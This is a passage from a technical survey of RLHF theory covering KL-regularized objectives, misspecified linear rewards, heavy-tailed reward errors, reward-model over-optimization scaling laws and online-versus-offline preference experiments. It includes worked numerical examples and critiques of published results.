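π* matches people's preferences in general only if β = 1 and the reference model is uniform. Suppose 51% of people prefer a to b. If the reference model gives each response half the time, π* gives a 51% of the time at β = 1 and 60% at β = 0.1. If the reference model gives a only 10% of the time, π* gives it 10.4% of the time at β = 1. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect differences in length are partly responsible, since a response's probability falls roughly exponentially with its length.

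Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which in Bayesian terms means β = 1 and a flat prior over all strings of tokens. Their first version did badly, with OPT-1.3B, a small language model, reaching a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Perplexity is high when a model spreads its probability over many unlikely tokens, and most strings of tokens are meaningless. They then kept the entropy bonus only for responses whose probability under the reference model met a threshold, and used the KL penalty for the rest. At β = 1, this lowered the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

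The experiment supports both sides. The reference model does skew the proportions, but without it the reward model couldn't keep the output readable. Matching proportions also makes sense only if labellers disagree because their tastes differ. If 49% of them chose the worse answer to a factual question by mistake, a model that reproduced their mistakes would be no improvement.

Most theoretical work chooses which loss to measure by convention. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study training on the corrections that users make to a model's drafts, and follow the RLHF literature in measuring loss against π*. They also assume that, for any two texts, the odds that a user edits the first into the second, rather than the reverse, equal the second's probability under π* divided by the first's, with β known. If users also always have some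 chance of writing the best text outright, repeated edits of any draft converge to π*. π* would then describe how users edit, although it is odd that their editing should depend on the reference model.

Misra and colleagues ran experiments in which language models simulated the users. They tried several values of β for DPO and chose among them using held-out edits. They compared methods by the average amount of editing, which is the true cost without the KL term.

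## When the true reward is not linear in the features

Every guarantee for linear rewards so far assumes that some parameter θ* reproduces the true reward exactly. Xiong and colleagues make this their first assumption, and Zhao and colleagues likewise assume that their general reward class contains the true reward. Real preferences are unlikely to be so simple. Readers may want one example in an explanation and not care about a second, which no linear function of the number of examples can describe. When the true reward lies outside the class, the reward model is misspecified, and the resulting error remains however many comparisons the labellers supply.

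### The part of the error that stays

As comparisons from a fixed source accumulate, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ settles at the parameter θ̄ that fits preferences best on average over pairs from that source. The reward error then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta(x,a)=\langle\hat\theta-\bar\theta,\phi(x,a)\rangle+\rho(x,a),\qquad \rho(x,a)=\langle\bar\theta,\phi(x,a)\rangle-r^*(x,a).$$

The sampling error ⟨θ̂ − θ̄, φ⟩ shrinks like 1/√n, but the residual ρ does not shrink as n grows. The variance formula for the penalized loss doesn't depend on linearity, so setting Δ = ρ gives the loss that remains with unlimited comparisons. This floor, which is derived here and is not a published theorem, depends on the variance of ρ, divided by β, under the policies between π* and the Gibbs policy of the limiting fit. If ρ is small compared with β, the floor is about Var(ρ)/(2β), where the variance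 is under π*. With n comparisons, the expected loss is roughly the floor plus a term of order 1/n, because θ̂ is nearly unbiased for θ̄ and so the product of the sampling error and ρ averages out.

If the residual has a standard deviation of 0.05 under π* and β = 0.1, the loss cannot fall below 0.0125, however many comparisons are collected. The earlier estimate for d = 100 was that 125,000 comparisons would give a loss of 0.01. With this residual, the same number would give a loss of about 0.02.

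Misspecification also makes θ̄ depend on the source of the pairs. If the linear model is correct, θ̄ equals θ* for every source that covers all feature directions, so a badly chosen source only increases the number of labels needed. Otherwise, θ̄ fits best on the pairs that labellers saw, and ρ can be large on the responses that π* or the trained policy would give.

### Three answers and one feature

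Suppose an answer can contain zero (a), one (b) or two (c) examples, and the only feature is the number of examples. People want one example and are indifferent to a second, so the true rewards are 0, 1 and 1. The reference model produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and β = 0.25.

If both answers in each pair come from the reference model, it produces the pair a–b with probability 0.468, a–c with probability 0.012 and b–c with probability 0.0078. Labellers prefer b to a, and c to a, 73.1% of the time, and they split evenly between b and c. With unlimited data, the slope θ therefore solves

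$$0.468\,\big(0.731-\sigma(\theta)\big)+0.012\cdot 2\,\big(0.731-\sigma(2\theta)\big)+0.0078\,\big(0.5-\sigma(\theta)\big)=0,$$

which gives θ̄ = 0.946.

This fit is nearly perfect on typical data. It predicts that labellers prefer b to a 72.0% of the time, and pairs of a and b make up 96% of the pairs with two different answers. Its average log-loss on fresh pairs from the reference model is 0.0018, or 0.3%, above the lowest possible value. But it scores c at 1.89 instead of 1. The reference model gives b 39 times as often as c, so the trained policy gives c more often than b if c's estimated reward exceeds b's by more than β log 39 = 0.92. The estimated difference is 0.946, so c becomes the more frequent answer.

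The trained policy π̂ gives c in 52% of its answers, compared with 2.4% for π*. By the KL identity, the penalized loss is 0.314. The small-error approximation gives 0.043, which is too low because the variance of the error is 0.021 under π* but 0.22 under π̂.

All of this loss comes from the KL term. The average true reward of π̂ is 0.98, slightly above the 0.97 of π*, because c is as good as b. The fit does not guarantee that c is good. If a second example spoiled the answer, making c worth 0, the slope would still be 0.87, and π̂ would give c 45% of the time. Its average true reward would be 0.53, compared with 0.97 for π*, and its penalized loss would be 0.69.

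### What another round of labels repairs

The obvious remedy is to have people compare the trained policy's own answers, as in the iterative methods described earlier. The table shows the limiting fit for several sources of pairs, again with the original rewards 0, 1 and 1.

| Source of the pairs | Slope | Share of a, b, c | Penalized loss | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.95 | 2%, 46%, 52% | 0.31 | 0.98 |
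| Ten from the reference model for each one from π̂ | 0.85 | 3%, 55%, 42% | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Equal numbers from both | 0.47 | 17%, 71%, 12% | 0.073 | 0.83 |
| π̂ only | 0.08 | 52%, 46%, 2% | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| π* (unavailable in practice) | 0.49 | 15%, 72%, 13% | 0.072 | 0.85 |

Pairs from π̂ mostly compare b with c, where the second example adds no reward. But a linear reward has only one slope, which cannot be 1 between a and b and 0 between b and c. Refitting to the new pairs alone makes the slope almost zero, and the policy goes back to giving no example half the time. If the researcher refits to only the latest round each time, the slope goes from 0.95 to 0.08 and then alternates between about 0.92 and 0.09 forever.

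Pooling equal numbers of old and new pairs removes 77% of the loss. The lowest loss any slope gives is 0.072, at a slope of about 0.51, so more rounds hardly help. The researcher has to change the features to remove the rest. An indicator for "at least one example" would make the true reward exactly linear.

When r* lies in the class, adding valid comparisons from any source can only improve the guarantee. Under misspecification, the outcome depends mostly on the mixing ratio, and the theorems for correctly specified rewards don't show how to choose it.

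### How badly the fit can extrapolate

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect misspecification amplification. They study least-squares regression where some function in the class is within ε of the truth at every point. Let C be the largest ratio between a point's probability at deployment and its probability in the training data. With unlimited data, the squared error at deployment is at most of order Cε². They construct a class of two functions for which this error comes arbitrarily close to Cε². One function spreads its error evenly, while the other has all its error in a region that is rare in the training data. The second has slightly lower training error, so least squares selects it.

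The slope of 0.95 behaves like the second function. The variance of its error is 25 times as large under π̂ as under the reference model, and π̂ gives c 52 times as often as the reference model does.

Amortila and colleagues also give a method, disagreement-based regression, that avoids the factor C. It compares two candidate functions only at points where their predictions differ by more than a threshold τ, which must be at least 3ε. It then chooses the function with the smallest worst-case excess loss across these comparisons. The three-answer example, with observed rewards and no shift, has ε = 1/3, so τ can be 1. A direct calculation shows that the criterion rejects a slope of 0.95 and accepts slopes between about 0.45 and 0.75, for which the penalized loss is at most 0.15. The method needs observed rewards and a bound on ε, although an extension adapts to an unknown ε.

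For linear classes, a good choice of training responses limits the amplification. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show that if rewards are within ε of a linear function of d features, a learner who observes exact rewards at no more than 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen responses can estimate every reward to within ε(1 + √(2d)). Putting this error into the earlier ζ²/(2β) bound gives a floor of order dε²/β. For d = 100, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the learner needs at most about 630 responses and the bound on its loss is 0.11, whereas the best linear function would lose at most 0.0005.

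They also prove that getting more accuracy can take an impractical number of queries. In their hard problem, one response has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. The features are nearly orthogonal, so a linear function matches these rewards to within ε, but this doesn't help find the good response. With d = 1,280 and ε = 0.3, the construction allows 1.8 million responses, and finding the good one takes about 900,000 queries on average.

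The KL penalty makes this problem harmless at moderate β. If the reference model gives all 1.8 million responses equally often, its penalized loss at β = 0.1 is 0.0012, because even π* rarely gives the good response. The problem returns when β is small enough for π* to give that response most of the time.

Lattimore and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, where the average squared error is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d multiplying ε². That bound relies on the test data coming from the same distribution as the training data. RLHF doesn't meet this condition because its aim is to change which responses the model gives.

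### A theorem for the penalized objective

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, treat the penalized objective directly. Their learner observes noisy rewards, and some function in its class is within a known ζ of the true reward everywhere. The algorithm is the optimistic one described earlier, with ζ added to the uncertainty bonus. They state that the total penalized loss over T rounds is of order

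$$\frac1\beta\Big(d_{\mathcal R}\log(NT/\delta)+T\zeta^2\Big),$$

where d_R is the eluder dimension and N the number of functions in the class. The average loss per round would then level off at order ζ²/β, with no amplification.

The theorem as printed seems too optimistic. A misspecified fit can have an in-sample squared error of order Tζ², and the bonus must cover both that error and the constant λ in the uncertainty formula. The theorem sets λ to at least order Tζ² + d_R but multiplies the uncertainty by only √log(NT/δ), so the bonus can be far too small.

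The earlier problem with a single rare good response shows this even without misspecification. If the reference model gives K unrelated responses equally often and β = 1/(2 log K), then, as before, a learner that has not found the good response loses about ½ per round. Its chance of finding that response within T = K/4 rounds is at most about a quarter, so its total loss is usually about K/8. The conditions allow λ = √T, for which d_R is at most √T, and the stated bound then grows only like √K, up to logarithms.

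With a large enough multiplier, the same argument gives a lower bound of order d_R ζ²/β, which agrees with the factor of d in the bound derived from Lattimore and colleagues' estimate. Hong and colleagues leave comparisons and heavy-tailed errors to future work, so their theorem doesn't cover a misspecified linear reward fitted to preferences.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between a policy's estimated and true objective, rather than its suboptimality, without assuming that the reward class contains the true reward. The gap is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square reward error on the training data, where χ² is the χ²-divergence of the policy's responses from the training responses.

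For π̂ in the three-answer example, the two factors are 5.3 and 0.095, so the bound is 0.50, close to the actual gap of 0.44. Adding the corresponding bound for π* gives an upper bound of 0.65 on the penalized loss, about twice its true value. As Tang and colleagues note, one can't normally observe the root-mean-square error, because pairwise labels don't reveal the true reward.

### Errors with heavy tails

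The calculations above assume that the error is bounded. It could instead be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^{−ct}. For this case, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies have an arbitrarily high estimated reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If the true reward is light-tailed, it hardly changes under these policies.

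Suppose a reference response has an error above t with probability t⁻³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that raises their frequency to once in a thousand gains about 1.5 in estimated reward. Its KL divergence is 0.013, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is only 0.0013. Making the same kind of change further out in the tail gives arbitrarily large gains for arbitrarily small penalties. The estimated objective therefore has no maximum, and the normalizer in the Gibbs formula is infinite.

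With bounded features and weights, the estimated reward is bounded, so this cannot happen in the linear class. A finite version of the problem can still occur when the estimated reward of a rare response is too high, as in the three-answer example.

Light tails are not enough for a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent. An exponential tail is too heavy for this limit, because the normalizer becomes infinite at small β. They show that independence matters with an example in which the true reward is standard normal. The error is zero unless the true reward lies between −1 and 1, in which case the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4.

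The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but strong optimization selects mediocre responses with large errors. According to the paper, the true reward tends to 0 when one conditions on an increasingly high estimated reward. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because the selected responses are the best of the mediocre ones, though both limits are finite.

To measure tails, "Catastrophic Goodhart" scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the larger of the two, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. The paper also used discrete optimization to search for inputs that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with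 a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove light-tailed errors.

### Over-optimization as evidence about the residual

In over-optimization, the true reward falls while the estimated reward keeps rising. Along the Gibbs policies of a fixed estimate r̂, the same covariance rule implies that this begins when the covariance of the true reward with r̂ becomes negative. In the version of the example where c is worth 0, the true reward starts at 0.39 for the reference model and peaks at 0.72, at a KL divergence of 0.61. It then drops to 0.53 at β = 0.25 and 0.006 at β = 0.1. The example assumes unlimited comparisons, so the residual alone produces this curve.

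*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure such curves systematically. Its "gold" reward was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, used in place of human judgments. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and 90,000 of them were used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. With D the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed D(p − qD) for best-of-n sampling and D(p − q log D) for PPO, where p and q are fitted constants. Under PPO, the size of the reward model affected only q, the coefficient of the decline. A residual would produce this pattern if larger models can represent more of the gold reward, but larger models may also generalize better from the same data.

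Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it raised the estimated reward but not the gold reward at a given KL divergence, and its effect resembled that of early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, whatever their size and training data. The three-answer example shows that this isn't true in general. With the original rewards, a model that overrates both b and c by 0.2 has the same excess log-loss as the fitted slope, 0.0018, but its penalized loss is 0.0013, compared with 0.31 for the fitted slope, because it doesn't extrapolate wrongly from b to c.

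*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which uses GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, reports that the same PPO formula fits methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model. In its experiments, smaller models extrapolated more strongly along simple features such as length. This extrapolation is more direct evidence of a residual, since length, like the number of examples above, can track quality on typical answers but mislead beyond them.

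*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures how the gain in gold reward depends on the amount of data. It uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain is roughly proportional to √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. This form explains 97% to 99% of the variation and fits much better than growth proportional to M or √M. When log M is the smaller term, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 11%. Such slow growth would be hard to distinguish from a plateau at a residual floor.

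Their theory explains the logarithm without assuming a residual. It treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent normal variables, so comparisons provide no information about responses that no labeller has seen. The best of about M candidates is then only about √(2 log M) standard deviations above average. To avoid over-optimization, they recommend letting K grow at the same rate as log M. In this model, extrapolating from b to c can't cause errors in the reward estimate, because there are no features to extrapolate from. A linear reward model does extrapolate, so it can learn about unseen responses from few labels, but it can also be badly wrong about them.

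## Experiments on online and offline data collection

Researchers can test four predictions of the theory:

- Comparisons collected during training should give a better policy than the same number of comparisons in a fixed dataset.
- Sampling partly from an intermediate policy should beat sampling only from the reference model π₀.
- The penalized loss should fall like 1/n, and it should be smaller under a stronger penalty.
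- A greedy learner should do about as well as an optimistic one, unless β is small.

The theorems only partly support the first prediction. The hybrid bound of Xiong and colleagues doesn't show that online data help, and the two-stage theorem shows it only if the reference model covers the features well. For a fair test, both methods should get the same number of labels from the same labeller. They should also end at the same KL divergence from π₀, because a policy that moves further can earn more reward without doing better on the penalized objective J.

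### Simulations that satisfy the assumptions

The simulations described here fit a reward class that contains the true reward, so there is no misspecification. They use at most 100 responses, so every Gibbs policy can be computed exactly, without optimization error. These two problems matter most for language models, so the simulations are mainly a check on the proofs.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues tested mixed sampling on prompts x that are random unit vectors in 10 dimensions. Each of the five responses a has its own weight vector φ(a) of length 5, and the reward is ⟨x, φ(a)⟩. The reference model π₀ gives all five responses equally often. Mixed sampling drew half of its pairs from π₀ and half from the intermediate policy, while the other method drew the same total number from π₀ alone. Both methods used the same kind of labels and the same objective. Averaged over 10 repetitions, mixed sampling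 had a much smaller loss.

This result supports mixed sampling, but coverage probably doesn't explain it. The problem has 50 weights, but the data can determine only 40 of them because adding the same vector to all five φ(a) changes no comparison. If the prompts are spread evenly over the sphere, the coverage measure D²(x,a) is exactly 40 for every prompt and response, which is the smallest value possible. The earlier large-sample estimates then bound the loss by 40/(4βγn) with pairs from π*, and the bound with pairs from π₀ is no higher.

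The gain must come from something these limits leave out. Two responses from π₀ typically differ in reward by about 2.2, so labellers prefer the better one about 90% of the time and their votes reveal little. Pairs from the intermediate policy are more evenly matched, so more informative votes may explain the gain. It is also possible that the early estimates were still off by more than β, in which case the second stage corrects the overestimates that the policy has started to exploit.

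Testing the claim that coverage adds only a fixed number of labels would require varying D² across several reference models. The equal split also differs from the theorem, in which the size of the first stage doesn't change as the target loss shrinks. When n is large, an equal split therefore uses up to half of the labels unnecessarily, so the simulation may understate the benefit of mixing by as much as a factor of two.

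Zhao, Ye and colleagues also varied the KL weight. They report that it strongly affects the number of samples needed, and they take this as support for their bound. However, each β defines a different objective, so the loss depends on β even without training. The rewards for a given prompt have a variance of about 2, so for large β the untrained reference model has a loss of about 1/β, or 0.1 at β = 10 and 0.05 at β = 20. Training on n pairs gives a loss of about v/(2βn), where v/n is the variance of the reward error. At large β, the ratio of the trained model's loss to the untrained model's loss therefore doesn't depend on β. Plotting that ratio would show how much the penalty helps learning.

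### Checking the 1/n rate

Zhao, Ji and colleagues tested the rate directly, using observed rewards instead of comparisons. On a two-response problem from their lower-bound proof, they plotted the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of n, averaging 100 trials for each point, and fitted a straight line. A slope of −1 corresponds to a loss of order 1/n, and a slope of −½ to the slower 1/√n. The fitted slopes agreed with −1 for different reference policies.

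They ran the same test with a χ² penalty and found no dependence on coverage, as the theory predicts. They also multiplied this penalty by a factor α and reduced α in proportion to 1/n, keeping αn = 32,768. The bound for strongly convex penalties, which is of order 1/(αβn), then stays constant, and the measured loss also stayed constant.

The slope of −1 is good evidence that the older 1/√n bounds are too loose for this problem. It doesn't support pessimism, though, because plain least squares would have the same slope. On a fixed problem, the variance formula gives a loss of order 1/n for any estimate whose error shrinks like 1/√n. To show that pessimism matters, the simulation would have to include plain least squares and a response that the data barely cover.

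Three policies collected data for the linear problem, which had 100 possible responses. One was uniform, another put 90% of its probability on the four worst responses and spread the remaining 10% over all 100, and the last put 95% on the twenty worst and spread 5% over all 100. Each good response therefore made up 1%, 0.1% or 0.05% of the data, respectively. Under the KL penalty, the gap between the three loss curves was steady on logarithmic axes, so the losses differed by a constant ratio, as a multiplicative coverage factor predicts. Under the χ² penalty, the curves came close together at large sample sizes.

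These ratios reflect more than coverage, because the data-collecting policy is also the reference policy in the penalty, so each mixture has its own π* and objective. This also matters for the MNIST experiment, where the gap between two policies vanished as the sample grew. One policy was uniform, and the other chose response 0 half the time and sampled uniformly otherwise. If the ten digits are the responses, every digit other than 0 appears in 5% of the data under the second policy, instead of 10% under the first. The coverage ratios then differ by a factor of at most about two, which is easy to miss on a plot that spans several orders of magnitude.

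### Greedy choice against optimism

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* compares greedy and optimistic learners online. The prompts x and the six fixed responses a are random vectors with five entries between 0 and 1, and the reward is xᵀWa for a random 5 × 5 matrix W. The greedy learner uses the estimated rewards unchanged, while the optimistic learner adds 0.3 or 0.5 times the uncertainty ‖φ(x,a) − φ̄‖_{Σ⁻¹} to each one, where φ̄ is the average feature vector of the reference model's responses. In each round, every learner draws its second response from π₀ and observes one Bradley–Terry comparison.

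Over five repetitions at β = 1, the regret curves had very similar shapes, but the greedy learner's regret was slightly higher. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger constant in the greedy bound. That constant contains e^{2/β}, which is about 7.4 at β = 1, so such a small difference suggests that the factor comes mostly from how the bound is proved. The earlier large-sample calculation also suggested this.

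The simulation can't show where greedy sampling fails, however. In the problem that defeats a greedy learner, the reference model gives the only good response with probability e^{−1/(2β)}. At β = 1 that is 61%, so the learner would soon sample it without exploring. The greedy learner's regret also levelled off at β = 1/2 and β = 1/3, but even at β = 1/3 the good response would have a probability of 22%. A more demanding test would set β = 0.1, where the probability is 0.7% and the theory predicts dozens of wasted rounds.

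The rewards as described also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 that the theorem assumes, since xᵀWa averages about 3. The simulation is still a reasonable test at β = 1, because only reward differences between responses matter, and these are typically about 1.

For preferences that don't come from rewards, the most uncertain second response is hard to compute. The researchers replaced it with the winner of a tournament among one or three responses from the current policy, and again found similar curves. A tournament selects responses that the current estimate rates highly, rather than uncertain ones. With one response, the winner is another draw from the greedy policy. These experiments therefore compare the greedy learner with a slightly more selective version of itself.

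### A language model and a simulated labeller

Xiong and colleagues ran the main language-model test of their theory on Open-LLaMA-3B-V2, a small open model, with prompts from Anthropic's dataset of conversations with a helpful assistant. To make labels cheap and consistent, they replaced human labelers with the reward model UltraRM-13B and treated its scores as the true reward. They cite a figure that people agree with one another on only about 70% of comparisons, so using a fixed reward model also removes some of the difficulty of real RLHF.

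The offline dataset had about 77,000 pairs of responses, generated by a version of the 3B model that the researchers had fine-tuned on Anthropic's preferred responses. The hybrid method started with 25,000 of these pairs and collected 52,000 more during training, in three iterative steps. Each new pair contained one response from the current policy and one from π₀. All methods used β = 0.1.

The comparison had five entries:

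- a supervised baseline, trained to imitate preferred responses;
- offline DPO on all 77,000 pairs;
- RSO, which fits a reward model to the offline pairs, uses rejection sampling to draw responses from roughly its Gibbs policy, lets the reward model label them and then runs DPO on the result;
- multi-step RSO, which is the same except that it lowers the penalty in stages, as described in the first section, so that rejection sampling keeps more responses;
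- the hybrid method, with DPO as the training algorithm.

The researchers also tested each model on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a different dataset. In the table, the GPT-4 score is the share of 100 familiar prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model to offline DPO, counting ties as half.

| Method | True reward, familiar prompts | True reward, unfamiliar prompts | Mean length | GPT-4 score |
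|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 0.27 | −0.21 | – | – |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 241 | 0.50 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 275 | 0.53 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 240 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid | 2.67 | 2.46 | 263 | 0.65 |

The hybrid method gained 0.52 over offline DPO with the same number of labels from the same labeller, so the comparison meets two of the three conditions for a fair test. But multi-step RSO achieved 0.44 of this gain, or 85%, without any new labels. The remaining 0.08 is the benefit of having UltraRM label 52,000 pairs that include the current policy's responses, instead of using the same number of labels on the original model's pairs and using a learned reward model to score the rest.

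The theorems don't explain most of the improvement from 2.15 to 2.59. With exact training and matching function classes, DPO and a reward model with an exact optimizer would produce the same Gibbs policy from the same comparisons. The two RSO methods differ from DPO in how they compute that policy, but the theory doesn't cover this difference because it assumes a perfect optimizer. Xiong and colleagues suspect that reward functions are simpler to learn than policies, so a reward model generalizes better from the same data.

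### Reward at equal divergence

Every run in the table used the same β, but real training stops short of the Gibbs policy, and different methods stop at different KL divergences from π₀. At β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.08 offsets 0.8 units of KL divergence, so the hybrid method beats multi-step RSO on J only if its divergence is less than 0.8 higher. It beats offline DPO on J only if its divergence is less than 5.2 higher. These margins are modest for language models. Xiong and colleagues note that Anthropic's PPO runs could exceed a divergence of 25 from the starting model, which at β = 0.1 would lower J by 2.5, more than the reward any model in the table gained over the supervised baseline on familiar prompts.

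The researchers therefore plotted the true reward of many saved models against their KL divergence. A higher curve means more reward at the same distance from π₀, which is the fairer comparison. Each iteration of the hybrid method produced a curve entirely above the previous one, and multi-step RSO's curve lay entirely above that of ordinary RSO. These curves are the experiment's strongest evidence that repeated sampling helps, because they rule out the explanation that later models had higher reward only because they moved further from π₀.

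Model selection may also matter. The researchers chose the offline DPO model by its true reward on validation prompts, because the model with the lowest validation loss wasn't the best. This strengthens the DPO baseline but uses information that a team with a fixed dataset wouldn't have.

### Unfamiliar prompts, length and a second judge

Xiong and colleagues report that the hybrid method is more robust to unfamiliar prompts because its reward drops by only 0.21, compared with 0.44 for offline DPO. The drop is a misleading measure here. The supervised baseline drops by 0.48 without any preference training, which suggests that the new prompts are simply harder to score well on. Measured as a gain over that baseline, every method did better on the unfamiliar prompts:

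| Method | Gain, familiar prompts | Gain, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.88 | 1.92 |
| RSO | 1.98 | 2.10 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.32 | 2.62 |
| Hybrid | 2.40 | 2.67 |

The hybrid method still has the largest gain, but it leads multi-step RSO by only 0.05 on the unfamiliar prompts. Online labels were therefore not the main source of robustness. The prompts were also more familiar to the labeller, UltraRM, than to the policies, because UltraRM's training data included UltraFeedback.

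Longer responses may also explain the rising scores, since reward models often favor length. The hybrid model's responses had an average length of 161 after one iteration, 243 after two and 263 after three, and the researchers acknowledge that this may account for part of the reward gain. Length can't explain all of the differences in the table, because multi-step RSO scored 0.44 higher than offline DPO at almost exactly the same length, and RSO's responses were the longest but its reward gain was small. However, the hybrid model's small lead over multi-step RSO came with responses about 10% longer.

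GPT-4 judged the models independently, but on only 100 prompts. It preferred the hybrid model to offline DPO on 42 prompts, preferred offline DPO on 13 and called the rest ties. Chance would almost never produce a split this uneven. It preferred multi-step RSO to offline DPO by 37 to 24, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. Counting a tie as half a win, the hybrid method scored 0.65 against offline DPO and multi-step RSO scored 0.57, a difference too small to be reliable with 100 prompts.

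The published GPT-4 results on unfamiliar prompts are inconsistent. The hybrid method's score is 0.59 in the summary, but its detailed counts of 25 wins, 21 losses and 54 ties work out to 0.52. The same counts are listed for RSO, so one row is probably a copying error.

Most models got their highest reward at a sampling temperature of 0.7, and the hybrid method's advantage over multi-step RSO was larger at low temperatures. The theorems describe the trained policy itself, which corresponds to a temperature of 1. Sampling at any other temperature changes the distribution of responses and its KL divergence from π₀.

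### The run with a larger model

In a second experiment, Xiong and colleagues ran the online algorithm without an offline dataset on Zephyr-SFT-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on 200,000 conversations generated by ChatGPT. In each of three iterations, they used UltraRM to compare responses to UltraFeedback prompts, then trained the model with DPO for two epochs on all the comparisons so far.

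The experiment used best-of-8 sampling from the main policy in place of the most uncertain second policy. This sampling can miss responses that the reward model scores too low, as in the citation example. The experiment therefore tests repeated training on new comparisons, but not the exploration rule that the theorem relies on.

The benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from a version of GPT-4. From the second iteration on, the online model had a higher win rate than the Zephyr project's offline DPO model and a model trained by imitating its own best-of-n responses. After three iterations it won 30.49% of the comparisons, or 24.17% after correcting for length, so about a fifth of its win rate was due to longer answers. A later version, with a stronger reward model and more carefully chosen prompts, reached 34.79% after the correction.

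The Zephyr baseline, trained with offline DPO, learned from UltraFeedback's labels of other models' responses, while the online model learned from UltraRM's labels of responses that the online model generated. The number of labels and the KL divergence weren't matched either. The result shows that the recipe works well in practice, but online data collection is only one of several differences that could explain it.

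### Good classifiers that write worse answers

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports experiments on over-optimization in which online methods clearly outperformed offline ones. Further experiments tested possible explanations one at a time. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap by itself. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at predicting which of two responses people prefer, but they generated worse responses.

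This is hard to explain by coverage alone, but it fits the earlier case of answers with zero, one or two examples. There, pooling in an equal number of pairs from the trained policy cut the penalized loss from 0.31 to 0.073, but the pooled fit predicted the original pairs less well. It estimated a 62% chance that people prefer one example to none, when the true figure was 73%. The trained policy's responses differ from those in the original data, so the fit that best predicts the original data needn't give the best policy.

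The DPO results in the 3B experiment support the same conclusion. Validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts preferences, typically reached its minimum before the true reward peaked. Xiong and colleagues got their best models after two to three epochs, when the models were already overfitting the preference data by the usual standard.

Song and colleagues require the estimated reward to be bounded, which suggests another reason why generating new responses can help, even if nobody labels them. DPO doesn't limit the reward a policy implies for responses missing from the data. A learned reward model that scores the policy's own responses, as in RSO, supplies some of those rewards. This would explain why the two RSO methods beat offline DPO on the same labels, although the experiment doesn't separate this effect from better generalization.

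Evidence that reference models cover good responses is easier to find. Zhao, Ye and colleagues point out that best-of-n sampling from the reference model is competitive with well-tuned PPO in open-ended conversation, and that reference models can solve most mathematics problems given several attempts. Both findings show that good responses turn up within a manageable number of tries, but not that the reward model is accurate on rare bad responses. D² requires both, and the second is the one that matters when a policy starts to exploit errors in the reward model.

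### Testing the rate on a language model

Neither experiment by Xiong and colleagues varied the number of labels at a fixed β, so neither measured a rate. Xiong and colleagues also didn't test the pessimistic version of DPO that their theory recommends for offline data. The rate is hard to measure partly because J(π*) is unknown for a language model. By the KL identity, J(π*) equals β times the average of log Z over prompts, where Z is the average of e^{r*/β} over responses from the reference model. In the 3B experiment, the best model's average reward was 2.4 above the supervised baseline's. At β = 0.1, a response with that much extra reward counts e²⁴ (about 26 billion) times as much as a typical one, so Z depends on responses that ordinary sampling almost never produces.

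A test of the rate doesn't need J(π*), however. For any trained model, sampling gives estimates of its average reward and its KL divergence, and therefore of J. Suppose a researcher trains models on n, 4n and 16n comparisons, and calls their penalized objectives J₁, J₂ and J₃. If the loss is a fixed floor plus a constant times n^{−p}, the floor and J(π*) both cancel:

$$\frac{J_2-J_1}{J_3-J_2}=4^{\,p}.$$

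The ratio is 4 if the loss falls like 1/n and 2 if it falls like 1/√n. With the 3B experiment's budget, the three datasets could have about 4,800, 19,000 and 77,000 pairs. Each model would need the same data source and β. Training would also have to stop equally close to the Gibbs policy for each model, because a changing optimization error would distort the ratio.

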